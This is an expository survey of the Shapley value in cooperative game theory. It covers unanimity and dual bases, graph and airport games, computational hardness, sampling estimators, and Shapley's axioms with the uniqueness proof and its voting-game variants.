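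There are 2^n − n − 1 groups of at least two players, which is also the number of dimensions to fill. Béal and colleagues prove that if one chooses any k for each group, the resulting games are a basis for all games with zero Shapley value. Adding the n games u_1, …, u_n, in which one player earns 1 by himself, gives a basis for the space of all games. In that basis the coefficient of u_i is player i's Shapley value, a result the authors trace to Yokote, Funaki and Kamijo. For the glove game, write d_O for the dog eat dog game of the group O. Then

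v = (2/3)u_1 + (1/6)u_2 + (1/6)u_3 − (1/6)d_12 − (1/6)d_13 + (1/3)d_23 − (1/3)d_123.

The first three terms describe a game in which the players work separately and earn 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The other four terms contain everything about gloves and pairs but don't affect the payoffs.

Béal and colleagues also describe all games with zero Shapley value. Each is defined by a "synergy" function π on coalitions, which can be any function that is zero for single players. The worth of S is the sum of π(S ∪ i) − π(S) over all players i outside S. They call these "paper tiger" games because the gains an outsider offers disappear once he joins. The grand coalition has no outsiders, so it is worth zero. If π is the three-player unanimity game u_N, a pair is worth 1 because the missing player would complete the group, which gives the scapegoat game again. Two games have the same Shapley value if and only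 if their difference is a paper tiger game.

The argument for disregarding such games is that adding a group unable to cooperate should not affect the payoffs. This is persuasive if the grand coalition is certain to form, because the extra games add nothing to v(N). It is less persuasive if the players might leave, because adding the scapegoat game to u_N leaves the Shapley value at 1/3 each but turns a game with many stable divisions into one with none.

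Reversing all n! orders gives the same n! orders, so the average worth of player i together with everyone before him equals the average worth of player i together with everyone after him. If C is the coalition before him, then he and everyone after him form N \ C. We can therefore replace the marginal contribution v(C ∪ i) − v(C) in the coalition formula with v(N \ C) − v(C), keeping the same weights. Narahari gives this version and points out that the value depends only on the differences in worth between each coalition and its complement, the set of all players outside it.

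Raising both worths by the same amount therefore changes nobody's payoff. Suppose one buyer in the glove market will pay 50 cents for a single left glove, and another will pay 50 cents for two right gloves together. Then v(1) and v(23) rise from 0 to ½. The three traders together still earn a dollar, either from a pair or from the two separate sales, and the Shapley value is still (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

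Part of the loss occurs under every linear value that treats players alike, whatever its weights. *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (Kiang, 2026) describes a division of the space of games into three parts, in one of which all such values are zero. These values can depend only on the total worth, for each player and each size, of the coalitions of that size that contain the player. With three players these totals determine the whole game, but with ten they supply only 91 independent numbers, compared with the game's 1,023 coalition worths. Suppose players 1 and 2 in a four-player firm make one product and players 3 and 4 make another, so the game is u_12 + u_34. If the partners change and the game becomes u_13 + u_24, each player still belongs to one productive pair, and any three players can still make one product. Each player's Shapley value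 is ½ in both games, and every other linear value that treats players alike also gives each player the same payoff in both.

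## Closed-form allocations and the cost of computing them

The firm's game u_12 + u_34 has 15 coalitions but only two non-zero dividends, so computing a player's Shapley value takes a single division. The formula φ_i(v) = Σ Δ_T/|T| has one term for each non-zero dividend that player i shares in, so a game with few non-zero dividends has a short exact formula however many players it has. In the game 2u_123 + u_45, Czarnecki and colleagues calculate 2/3 for each of players 1, 2 and 3 and 1/2 for each of players 4 and 5 without evaluating all 31 coalitions.

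### Graph games

In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) studied games whose players are the nodes of a graph with weighted edges. A coalition is worth the total weight of the edges that have both ends inside it. Their example is cities dividing the income from the highways that connect them.

An edge between i and j adds its weight w_ij to every coalition that contains both players, which is what the game w_ij · u_ij does. The dividend of each pair is therefore the weight of its edge, and all other dividends are zero. Splitting each dividend equally gives

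φ_i(v) = ½ Σ w_ij, summed over all other players j.

Suppose that four towns have roads earning 8 (between towns 1 and 2), 4 (1 and 3), 6 (2 and 3) and 10 (3 and 4). The Shapley value splits each road's income equally between its two towns, so towns 1 to 4 get 6, 7, 10 and 5, which add up to the total income of 28. With 20 towns, this method uses the incomes of at most 190 roads, while the general formula uses the worths of more than a million coalitions.

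Deng and Papadimitriou proved the formula from the coalition weights instead. In player i's value, the coalitions of size k that contain both i and j have a total weight of (k − 1)/(n(n − 1)). Summing this from k = 2 to n gives ½. They extended the result to weights on groups of k players, where each member gets 1/k of the weight. Every game has this form if groups of all sizes are allowed, because the weights are then the dividends. The formula is useful only when few of the weights are nonzero.

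The Shapley value of a graph game is easy to compute, but it can be hard to check whether it is in the core. The members of a coalition S together receive v(S) plus half the weight of the edges that connect S to the outside. If no weight is negative, every coalition gets at least its own worth, so the value is in the core. But if the road between towns 3 and 4 loses 10 instead of earning 10, town 4 pays 5 and would do better alone. Deng and Papadimitriou showed that, with many towns and several loss-making roads, finding out whether any group would do better on its own is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

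### The airport game

Three aircraft use the same airport. A runway long enough for the small one costs 6, the medium one needs a runway costing 10, and the large one needs a runway costing 15. The worth of a coalition is now a cost, and φ gives each player's bill. Since a long runway also serves small aircraft, a coalition costs only as much as its largest member:

c(1) = 6, c(2) = c(12) = 10, c(3) = c(13) = c(23) = c(123) = 15.

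Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, found a short formula for all games of this kind. The formula gives the same result as an earlier rule for landing charges, which Márkus, Pintér and Radványi (2026), in *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games*, trace to Baker in 1965 and Thompson in 1971. The rule divides the runway into stretches and splits the cost of each equally among the aircraft that need it.

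| Stretch | Cost | Small pays | Medium pays | Large pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Whole runway | 15 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

The dividends give the same charges, but with a more complicated calculation. The single aircraft have dividends of 6, 10 and 15, the pairs −6, −6 and −10, and all three together 6. In any airport game with positive costs, the dividend of a coalition T is the cost of its smallest aircraft, positive if T has an odd number of members and negative if it has an even number, so no dividend is zero. With 20 aircraft, the dividend formula has over half a million terms for each aircraft, while Baker and Thompson's rule has at most 20, one for each stretch of runway.

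The stretches correspond to a different set of basic games. The dual unanimity game on T has the worths

ū_T(S) = 1 if S contains at least one member of T, and ū_T(S) = 0 otherwise.

A coalition "meets" T if the two have a member in common, so ū_T is worth 1 to the coalitions that meet T. The third stretch costs 5 as soon as the large aircraft is present, and the first costs 6 as soon as any aircraft is, so

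c = 6ū_123 + 4ū_23 + 5ū_3.

The members of T also share ū_T equally. The first of them to arrive raises the worth from 0 to 1, so that player's marginal contribution is 1. Each member of T is equally likely to arrive first, so each gets 1/|T|, and players outside T get nothing. In u_T the last member of T to arrive has the marginal contribution of 1 instead, but the average is the same. Linearity then gives the charges of 2, 4 and 9.

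The name comes from the dual of a game, in which a coalition S is worth v(N) − v(N \ S), the amount the full group would lose if S left. In a unanimity game the group loses its dollar as soon as one member of T leaves, so the dual of u_T is ū_T. A game and its dual have the same Shapley value, because the value depends only on the difference in worth between each coalition and its complement, which is the same in both games. Taking the dual twice gives back the original game, so the dual unanimity games are also a basis, meaning that every game is a linear combination of them in exactly one way.

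The same rule applies when 60 small, 30 medium and 10 large aircraft land. All 100 share the first 6 units of cost equally, the 40 medium and large aircraft share the next 4, and the 10 large aircraft share the last 5. The charges per landing are 0.06 for small aircraft, 0.16 for medium and 0.66 for large. Computing these Shapley values takes three divisions, although the game has 100 players and about 10^30 coalitions.

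Márkus and colleagues extend the method from a runway to a branching irrigation ditch, where each farmer needs all the sections between his farm and the stream. In one of their examples, farmer 1 has his own section, which costs 12. A section costing 5 leads to farmer 2, and another costing 8 continues from there to farmer 3. The game is 12ū_1 + 5ū_23 + 8ū_3, and the farmers pay 12, 2½ and 10½. No group pays more than the cost of the sections it needs, because its members pay only for those sections and together never pay more than their full cost.

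### Every game as a set of facilities

Runway stretches and ditches are facilities whose cost is the same however many people use them. Dubey (2024), in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*, showed that every game can be described with such facilities. Each player must use certain facilities, and a coalition's worth is the total cost of the facilities its members use. A facility with a negative cost is a subsidy. When the users of each facility split its cost equally, every player pays his Shapley value. Dubey asked students, actors, politicians and others who knew no game theory how to divide the costs, and reports that they invariably found the equal split evident.

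The existence of such a description follows from the dual unanimity games being a basis, with one facility for each non-zero coefficient. In the glove game the coefficients are

v = ū_1 + ū_23 − ū_123.

Here the amounts are earnings. One stall pays a party one dollar in total for its left gloves, and another pays one dollar in total for its right gloves. Admission to the market costs one dollar for the whole party. A trader with one glove earns a dollar and spends it on admission, while two traders with matching gloves earn two dollars and keep one. Player 1, who has the only left glove, gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the other two, who each have a right glove, get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each.

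The stalls are fictitious, since nobody in the actual market pays for an odd glove. Applying their division to the actual market assumes that only the worths matter, not how they arise. Dubey points out that Shapley stated this assumption as the first axiom in his 1951 note. Game theorists later overlooked it because they came to treat the game and v as the same thing. Someone who thinks that the source of the worths should affect the division can therefore accept equal sharing of real runways but object to equal sharing of fictitious stalls.

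When some coalitions can't form, unanimity games and their duals can give different allocations. Suppose the only possible coalitions are {1}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, with costs of 1, 2 and 4. The dual games represent these costs as a facility for player 1 costing 2, a facility for players 2 and 3 costing 3, and a rebate of 1 for all three. Sharing each equally among its users gives charges of 5/3, 7/6 and 7/6. (Dubey's paper prints 7/3 for players 2 and 3, evidently a slip, as the charges must add up to 4.) With unanimity games, the coefficients are 1, 2 and 1, and each player pays 4/3. Dubey favours the facilities. A facility costs the same whichever of its users come, so there is no reason to charge them differently, whereas the case for splitting a unanimity game equally depends on comparing players across coalitions, some of which are missing here.

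### Where the short formulas run out

An easy game can look hard in the wrong basis. *Power in Sharing Networks with a priori Unions* (Aleandri, Ciardiello and Di Liddo, 2025) measures the power of firms that license technology to firms in other sectors. A coalition earns α for every direct licence its members can grant outside their own sector and β for every sublicence the recipients could grant. If two members from the same sector can reach the same recipient, its sublicences count only once. In an example with ten firms in three sectors, the game has only 19 non-zero dividends (coefficients in the unanimity basis) out of 1,023. The dividend is 4α + 9β for firm 1 alone, −2β for firm 1 with either of the two other firms in its sector, and 2β for all three, so firm 1's Shapley value is 4α + (23/3)β.

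The dividends become unwieldy as more firms have neighbours in common, so Aleandri and colleagues computed the value through the potential, a number assigned to each game that changes by a player's Shapley value when that player leaves. Dual unanimity games lead to the same formula more directly. A recipient that can sublicense to d firms adds βd to a coalition's worth once the coalition includes at least one of its neighbours in a given sector. This is the game βd · ū_T, where T is the set of those neighbours, and the members of T share βd equally. If T has five members, this game alone has 31 non-zero dividends, which is why the dividends become unwieldy.

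Switching to the dual basis doesn't always reduce the number of terms. Serrano's parliament has one party with 35 seats and five with 13 each, and a coalition needs 51 seats to win. Those seven numbers define the game, yet 31 of its 63 dividends are non-zero. No coalition can hold exactly 50 seats, so a coalition wins exactly when the remaining parties lose. The game is therefore its own dual, and the dual basis also needs 31 terms.

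If a game has no special structure, evaluating the formulas requires going through every coalition or every arrival order. Twenty players can form 1,048,575 non-empty coalitions and arrive in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. A computer that takes a millisecond to compute each coalition's worth would need under 18 minutes for 20 players, but about 35 years for 40.

Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing the Shapley value is #P-complete for weighted majority games, in which each player has a positive whole number of votes and a coalition is worth 1 if it has a majority and 0 otherwise. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, where any proposed solution is easy to check, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. No fast method can therefore compute the value in all weighted majority games unless every problem in #P has a fast method too.

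The proof reduces a counting problem to computing a Shapley value in a weighted voting game. The problem is to count the subsets of some given whole numbers that add up to exactly half the total. It is #P-complete even when all solutions have the same number of members, k. Deng and Papadimitriou assigned each number to a separate player as his votes and added a player with one vote. The added player turns a losing coalition into a winning one exactly when the players before him hold half of the original total. With n players including him, each solution contributes k!(n − k − 1)!/n! to his Shapley value. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the solutions are {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Each contributes 2! · 2!/5! = 1/30, so the added player's value is 1/15. Multiplying this value by 30 gives the number of solutions, 2.

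This argument needs a calculation after the value is known. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, call the result "#P-metric-complete" and prove a stronger version that restricts this final calculation. They also show that the calculation can't be dropped entirely, so the value multiplied by n! cannot equal the count in every puzzle.

The hard cases in the theorem have numbers of votes with many digits. When the numbers are small, the values can be computed quickly by counting the coalitions of each size and vote total without listing them. In the parliament, the large party is decisive when two or three of the five small parties have arrived before it. There are ten ways to choose two and ten ways to choose three, so its value is 10 · 2! · 3!/6! + 10 · 3! · 2!/6! = 1/3. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*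 (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds the values of all n players in time proportional to nq log q, where q is the quota, compared with n²q for the best earlier methods. A parliament with a few hundred seats is easy to handle, but adding one digit to every party's number of votes makes q about ten times as large.

Kakimura and Terai note that approximating the value within a constant factor is also intractable unless P = NP. In the election puzzle, the extra player's value is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Even an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two would have to distinguish zero from every positive number, so it would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

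### Sampling orders

An estimate with a small absolute error is much easier to get. One draws m arrival orders at random, with all n! equally likely, and averages each player's marginal contributions over them:

φ̂_i = (1/m) Σ [v(P ∪ i) − v(P)], summed over the m sampled orders,

where P is the set of players who arrive before i. Each order requires at most n worths, which give the contributions of all n players at once.

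The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples is the true value. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) gives a short proof. Each order gives the player exactly one marginal contribution, whose expected value over a random order is the Shapley value by definition. The average of m such draws has the same expectation. The players' estimates add up to v(N) because their payoffs in every order do. The same procedure works when the orders have unequal probabilities, although drawing them is harder when some players must arrive before others.

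The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many orders. In the glove game, player 1 gets a dollar in two orders out of three, and the standard error of his estimate is 0.047 with 100 orders and 0.0047 with 10,000. For a guarantee, *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent draws can stray. If a player's marginal contributions all lie in an interval of length L, the probability that his estimate is off by ε or more is at most

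2 exp(−2mε²/L²).

Dividing the permitted probability of failure by n makes the bound hold for all players at once. In a voting game L is 1, so with 20 players, 33,423 orders are enough for every estimate to be within 0.01 of the true value with 95% probability. That takes up to about 668,000 worths, or 64% of the 1,048,575 needed for the exact answer. With 40 players, the bound rises only to 36,889 orders, or about 1.5 million worths, while exact computation takes 1.1 trillion.

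These guarantees depend on the range of the contributions. In *Efficient Shapley-Based Influence Attribution in Social Networks* (2026), the players are the people who start spreading a message, and a coalition's worth is the expected number of people it reaches. The range can be as large as the network, so the required number of orders is proportional to (V²/ε²) ln(k/δ), where V is the size of the network, k the number of players, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. Each worth is also estimated from repeated simulations, which adds a second source of error.

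Bounding the error relative to the size of the value requires more structure in the game. *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) considers n people who share goods, where a coalition is worth the greatest total benefit its members can get from them. A person never adds more than the benefit he would get from having everything himself, and he adds that much when he arrives first, which happens in 1/n of the orders. His Shapley value is therefore at least 1/n of his largest possible contribution. Sampling a polynomial number of orders is then enough to estimate it within a factor of 1 + ε with high probability. In the election puzzle, by contrast, the player with one vote may be decisive in only a tiny fraction of orders, and a sample will usually miss them all.

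Sampling can't settle ties between players. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) tested the method on a seven-player game in which the worths of all 128 coalitions, including the empty one, were known. With 3,000 orders, the largest error for any player was typically about 0.00086. Two players had equal values, so no number of orders can establish a ranking between them. The same is true of players 2 and 3 in the glove game, where a finite sample will usually put one ahead by chance.

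*Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if a game splits into separate parts, a single order gives each part's exact total. In 2u_123 + u_45, players 1, 2 and 3 get 2 between them in every order, and players 4 and 5 get 1. Sampling error therefore affects only the division within each part.

Pairing each sampled order with its reverse can also improve the estimate. In a graph game, averaging over one order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley value, because each end of an edge arrives last in one of the two orders and gets the edge's full weight once. In the glove game, pairing halves the variance of player 1's estimate, from 1/9 with two independent orders to 1/18 with an order and its reverse.

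*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) still counted order sampling among the most effective general methods, along with two based on regression. The regression methods use a theorem, proved by Charnes and colleagues in 1988, that among all additive games with the same total v(N), the one closest to v gives each player his Shapley value. The distance between the games is a sum of squared differences over coalitions, in which a coalition of s players has a weight of 1/(s(n − s)(n choose s)). With three players the weights are all equal, and the additive game closest to the glove game assigns the single players 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In practice, the regression methods fit the additive game to a sample of coalitions.

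Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, compared eleven methods on eight games with 14 to 101 players. The players were inputs to a machine-learning model, such as words or image regions, and a coalition's worth was the model's output using only the coalition's inputs. When each method used about 100 worths per player, order sampling had an average rank of 5.62. Its mean squared error was at least three times that of LeverageSHAP, a regression method that fits an additive game, and at least nine times that of OddSHAP, their own method. Since the squared error of order sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders, matching OddSHAP would have taken at least nine times as many orders.

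OddSHAP also samples every coalition together with its complement. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that this pairing separates the fit to the differences v(S) − v(N \ S), which determine the Shapley value, from the fit to the sums v(S) + v(N \ S), which are irrelevant to it. OddSHAP then adds the most important interactions among odd numbers of players to the fit. Pairing gave smaller errors in all their comparisons, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in general, because m paired coalitions provide only m/2 independent observations. OddSHAP also needs more than about ten worths per player before it can fit any interactions, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of worths unless the number of interactions is limited.

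## Shapley's axioms and the uniqueness proof

Equal division needs only one worth, v(N), and a single marginal vector needs n. Sampling thousands of arrival orders to estimate the Shapley value is therefore worthwhile only if there is a reason to prefer it to these simpler rules. Shapley gave a reason by listing a few axioms that a value might reasonably satisfy and proving that only one value satisfies them all.

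### The four axioms

Efficiency requires the payoffs in every game v to add up to the worth of the grand coalition:

Σ φ_i(v) = v(N), summed over all players i.

Symmetry requires equal payoffs for players who contribute equally:

φ_i(v) = φ_j(v) whenever v(S ∪ i) = v(S ∪ j) for every S that contains neither i nor j.

The null-player axiom requires a payoff of zero for a player who never adds anything:

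φ_i(v) = 0 whenever v(S ∪ i) = v(S) for every S that does not contain i.

Additivity concerns two games with the same players. In their sum v + w, each coalition S is worth v(S) + w(S), and the axiom requires

φ_i(v + w) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(w) for every player i.

Efficiency is hard to justify without superadditivity. In an example from Casajus, two players earn 2 each alone but only 3 together. He also notes that the null-player axiom excludes solidarity with unproductive players, and that under symmetry only productivity, as measured by v, can affect the payoffs.

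Shapley's own symmetry axiom requires that when the players of a game are relabeled, their payoffs are relabeled in the same way. This implies the version above, because swapping the names of two symmetric players leaves the game unchanged, so their payoffs must be equal. The converse is false, since a rule could pay the Shapley value in every game with a pair of symmetric players and use the fixed order 1, 2, 3 in all other games. This rule would treat symmetric players equally, but the payoffs in some games would depend on who is called player 1. The uniqueness proof needs only the weaker version, and the Shapley value satisfies both.

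In the glove game, efficiency and symmetry allow player 1 to get any amount a, with the other two players getting (1 − a)/2 each. The null-player axiom doesn't narrow this down, because none of the three players is null. Only additivity connects the glove game to other games, where the first three axioms restrict the payoffs more.

### The carrier axiom

Shapley used three axioms because he combined efficiency and the null-player axiom into one, the carrier axiom. A coalition D is a carrier of v if v(S) = v(S ∩ D) for every coalition S, so players outside D never change a coalition's worth. The axiom requires the payoffs to the members of every carrier D to sum to v(D).

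Narahari uses this version. The full set N is always a carrier, so the axiom implies efficiency. If player i is null, N \ i is also a carrier, and its members receive v(N \ i) = v(N). Since all n players together also receive v(N), player i gets zero. Conversely, efficiency and the null player axiom imply the carrier axiom. Players outside a carrier D are null and get nothing, so the members of D receive v(N), which equals v(D). When a trader with no glove joins the glove market as player 4, both {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4} are carriers worth a dollar, so player 4 gets zero.

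*Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) points out that this equivalence can fail if some coalitions cannot form. Suppose that player 2 can join only after player 1, and that v(1) = 0 and v(12) = 1. Player 1 adds nothing when he joins, so he is null. But {2} cannot form, so it cannot be a carrier. The only carrier is {1, 2}, so the carrier axiom requires the two payoffs to add up to 1 but does not require player 1's to be zero.

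### The Shapley value satisfies all four

Three of the axioms follow quickly from the order formula. The payoffs in each arrival order add up to v(N), so their averages do too. A null player's marginal contribution is zero in every order, so his average is zero too. Additivity is part of the linearity used to derive the dividend formula.

To prove symmetry, Casajus takes two symmetric players, i and j, and pairs each order in which i arrives before j with the order in which the two trade places. Let P be the set of players who arrive before both of them, and Q the set of those who arrive between them. The earlier player contributes v(P ∪ i) − v(P) in the first order and v(P ∪ j) − v(P) in the second, and these are equal because i and j are symmetric. The later player joins P ∪ Q ∪ i in the first order and P ∪ Q ∪ j in the second. These coalitions have the same worth, and both become P ∪ Q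 ∪ {i, j}, so the later player's contribution is also the same in both orders. Within each pair, i and j each get the earlier player's contribution once and the later player's once, so their averages over all orders are equal.

### The uniqueness proof

Let φ be any value that satisfies the four axioms. The proof first finds the payoffs φ assigns in the game c·u_T, where T is a non-empty coalition and c is any real number.

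Players outside T are null in this game, so they get nothing. The members of T are symmetric, so they all get the same amount. By efficiency, the payoffs add up to c, so

φ_i(c·u_T) = c/|T| if i is in T, and 0 if not.

The sign of c makes no difference. When c is negative, the members of T share a loss equally.

Finding the payoffs in u_T and multiplying them by c would be shorter, but additivity alone doesn't justify that step. Additivity implies φ(2v) = φ(v + v) = 2φ(v), and Casajus shows in the same way that φ(cv) = cφ(v) for every fraction c. Additivity alone doesn't imply this for irrational c, because some additive functions of a real number are not proportional to it. Working with c·u_T from the start avoids the problem. Narahari instead replaces additivity with a condition on lotteries. If the game is v with probability p and w otherwise, a player's payoff in the averaged game pv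 + (1 − p)w must equal his expected payoff. Together with the carrier axiom, this implies that φ(cv) = cφ(v) for every real c.

The last step uses additivity. Every game is the sum of the games Δ_T·u_T in exactly one way, so its payoffs must be the sums of the payoffs in those games:

φ_i(v) = Σ Δ_T/|T|, summed over all T that contain i.

At most one value can therefore satisfy the four axioms. The formula is the dividend formula for the Shapley value, which satisfies them, so the Shapley value is the only one that does.

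In the glove game, the proof runs as follows:

| Game | Null players | Symmetric players | Total to share | Payoffs (players 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_12 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| u_13 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| −u_123 | none | 1, 2 and 3 | −1 | (−1/3, −1/3, −1/3) |
| Sum: the glove game | none | 2 and 3 | 1 | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |

The first three axioms determine the payoffs in each of the three component games. Adding the columns leaves 2/3 as the only possible payoff for player 1.

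*Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) proves that the axioms determine the value of a single game even if we apply them only to the games we can build by adding and subtracting that game and its subgames. A subgame is the game that remains when only some of the players are active. In the glove game, the subgame with players 1 and 2 is u_12, and the subgame with players 1 and 3 is u_13. The third component is u_123 = u_12 + u_13 − v, so we can build all the games in the table from the glove game and its subgames.

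### What each axiom rules out

The theorem needs all four axioms, because for each of them there is a rule that violates it and satisfies the other three:

| Rule | Payoffs in the glove game | Axiom violated |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the Shapley value | (4/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Efficiency |
| Marginal vector of the order 1, 2, 3 | (0, 1, 0) | Symmetry |
| Equal division of v(N) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Null player |
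| Equal division among non-null players | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Additivity |

Doubling the Shapley value preserves symmetry, additivity and the zero payoffs of null players, but it violates efficiency because the payoffs add up to twice the amount available. Casajus uses the example of paying every player zero, which also violates only efficiency.

The marginal vector of a fixed order is efficient, gives null players nothing and is additive. But it can violate symmetry by giving players 2 and 3 different amounts, although they have identical gloves. Random-order values differ from Shapley's because they allow unequal weights when averaging marginal vectors, so they can also violate symmetry.

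Equal division pays everyone v(N)/n. This is efficient and symmetric, and it is additive because the worths of the grand coalition add up when games are added. It violates the null player axiom, which we can see when the trader without a glove joins the three-player glove game and gets a quarter of the dollar. The original game has no null player, so the violation doesn't appear there. Equal division still satisfies a weaker condition, which *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) calls null player neutrality. If player i is null in two games whose grand coalitions have the same worth, then adding either game to a third must give i the same payoff. Under equal division, adding such a game whose grand coalition is worth 1 raises i's payoff by 1/n. Under the Shapley value, it doesn't change i's payoff.

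Equal division among the non-null players gives the trader without a glove nothing, and the other three still get 1/3 each. This rule is efficient, even when every player is null, because v(N) is then zero. It is also symmetric, because a player who is symmetric to a null player is also null. But it violates additivity. For example, it pays (1/2, 1/2, 0) in u_12 and (1/2, 0, 1/2) in u_13, which add up to (1, 1/2, 1/2). In the game u_12 + u_13, where player 1 has two left gloves, nobody is null and the total is 2, so the rule pays each player 2/3, even though player 1 is essential to both pairs.

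### Superadditive games

The proof applies the axioms to every game, including −u_123, in which three players lose a dollar by coming together. The axioms impose fewer conditions when they apply only to a smaller class of games, so more rules may satisfy them.

*On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975) reports that Shapley stated his 1953 theorem for superadditive games. The game −u_123 is not superadditive, because the pair of players 1 and 2 is worth 0 and player 3 alone is worth 0, but all three together are worth −1. The axioms therefore don't apply to this game, and we can't use the third row of the table.

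The remedy is to move the negative term to the other side of the equation:

v + u_123 = u_12 + u_13.

All four games are superadditive, so additivity applies to both sums and φ(v) + φ(u_123) = φ(u_12) + φ(u_13). The payoffs in the three unanimity games are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), so the payoffs in the glove game are again (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

The same argument works for any superadditive game, because every game is the difference of two positive games. Positive games are convex and therefore superadditive, so every game in the calculation is superadditive. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) states the theorem both for all games and for superadditive games alone. The argument also works if one applies the axioms only to convex games.

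### Voting games and the transfer axiom

In a voting game, each coalition is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The grand coalition wins, and a winning coalition still wins if more players join. The glove game and Serrano's parliament are both voting games. In 1954, Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed using the Shapley value of such games to measure voting power, which became known as the Shapley–Shubik index.

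Additivity places no restriction on rules for voting games, because the grand coalition is worth 2 in the sum of two voting games, so the sum is never a voting game. The other three axioms permit many rules. For example, one could divide the power equally among the non-null players, or give each player 1/3 in the glove game and use the Shapley value in all other voting games.

Shapley had asked whether axioms could single out a value on win-or-lose games alone. Dubey found that Shapley's original axioms do so if the class includes games in which a winning coalition can lose by gaining members. Let e be the game in which {1, 2} wins and every other coalition, including the full group, loses. Then u_12 = e + u_123, and the glove game is u_13 + e. Additivity gives payoffs of (1/6, 1/6, −1/3) in e from the first equation and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) in the glove game from the second. Without games like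 e, the axioms no longer determine a unique value.

For voting games, Dubey replaced additivity with a condition on two other ways of combining games. A coalition wins in v ∨ w if it wins in v or in w or in both, and it wins in v ∧ w only if it wins in both. His axiom, which later became known as the transfer axiom, requires

φ(v ∨ w) + φ(v ∧ w) = φ(v) + φ(w).

The transfer axiom requires φ(v ∨ w) + φ(v ∧ w) = φ(v) + φ(w), where v ∨ w and v ∧ w assign each coalition the larger and the smaller of its worths in v and w. Every additive value satisfies this axiom because (v ∨ w) + (v ∧ w) = v + w. Dubey proved that the Shapley value is the only rule on voting games that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and transfer. The same is true on the superadditive voting games, in which no two winning coalitions are disjoint.

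The glove game is u_12 ∨ u_13, since a coalition wins if it has player 1 and at least one of the others. The game u_12 ∧ u_13 is u_123. By the transfer axiom, the value of the glove game is therefore φ(u_12) + φ(u_13) − φ(u_123), the same calculation as before.

In general, the proof uses the minimal winning coalitions, which win but would lose if any member left. As Einy and Haimanko explain in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, every voting game combines the unanimity games on its minimal winning coalitions by the operation ∨. Suppose v has k of these coalitions, with k at least 2. Let T be one of them, and let w be the game that has only the others. Then v = w ∨ u_T, so

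φ(v) = φ(w) + φ(u_T) − φ(w ∧ u_T).

Each game on the right has at most k − 1 minimal winning coalitions. Repeating the step reduces φ(v) to payoffs in unanimity games, which the first three axioms determine. In the three-player majority game, the minimal winning coalitions are the three pairs. If T = {2, 3}, then w is the glove game and w ∧ u_T is u_123. The payoffs are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) + (0, 1/2, 1/2) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), or 1/3 each. The argument also covers superadditive voting games, because every coalition that wins in one of the smaller games also wins in v, and no two winning coalitions in v are disjoint.

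Malawski objects that the transfer axiom is mathematically convenient but has no natural interpretation. Dubey, Einy and Haimanko offered one in 2005 by restating the axiom as a condition on changes. If two games gain the same new winning coalitions, each player's power must change by the same amount in both. For example, making {1, 2} a winning coalition turns u_123 into u_12 and u_13 into the glove game. In both cases, players 1 and 2 must gain 1/6 each and player 3 must lose 1/3. This interpretation is clear, but the condition is demanding. Player 3 loses all his power in the first case and two-thirds of it in the second, and a measure that let his loss depend on his initial power would violate the axiom.

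*Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe 2026) relies less on the transfer axiom. It requires transfer only for games with no veto player, meaning a player without whom every coalition loses, and adds the axiom that a game and its dual have the same payoffs. Player 1 is a veto player in the glove game, so the weaker transfer axiom doesn't apply to it directly. In the dual game, player 1 wins alone, and players 2 and 3 win together. This game is the minimum ū_12 ∧ ū_13 of two dual unanimity games, whose maximum ū_12 ∨ ū_13 is ū_123. None of these games has a veto player, so transfer gives the dual the payoffs (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), and the axiom about duals gives the glove game the same payoffs. The rule that pays each player 1/3 in the glove game and the Shapley value in every other game satisfies all of Abe's axioms except the one about duals.

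Efficiency is also less natural when there is nothing to divide. Einy and Haimanko replace it with the requirement that one player's power can rise only if another's falls, and they strengthen the null-player axiom so that a player who decides every vote alone has power 1.

Dubey's theorem depends on votes having two options and two outcomes. *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index* (2020) studies voting games in which both the voters' choices and the result can take several levels of approval. The index extends to these games and still satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and transfer, but it is no longer the only index that does.

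## Objections to additivity and characterisations without it

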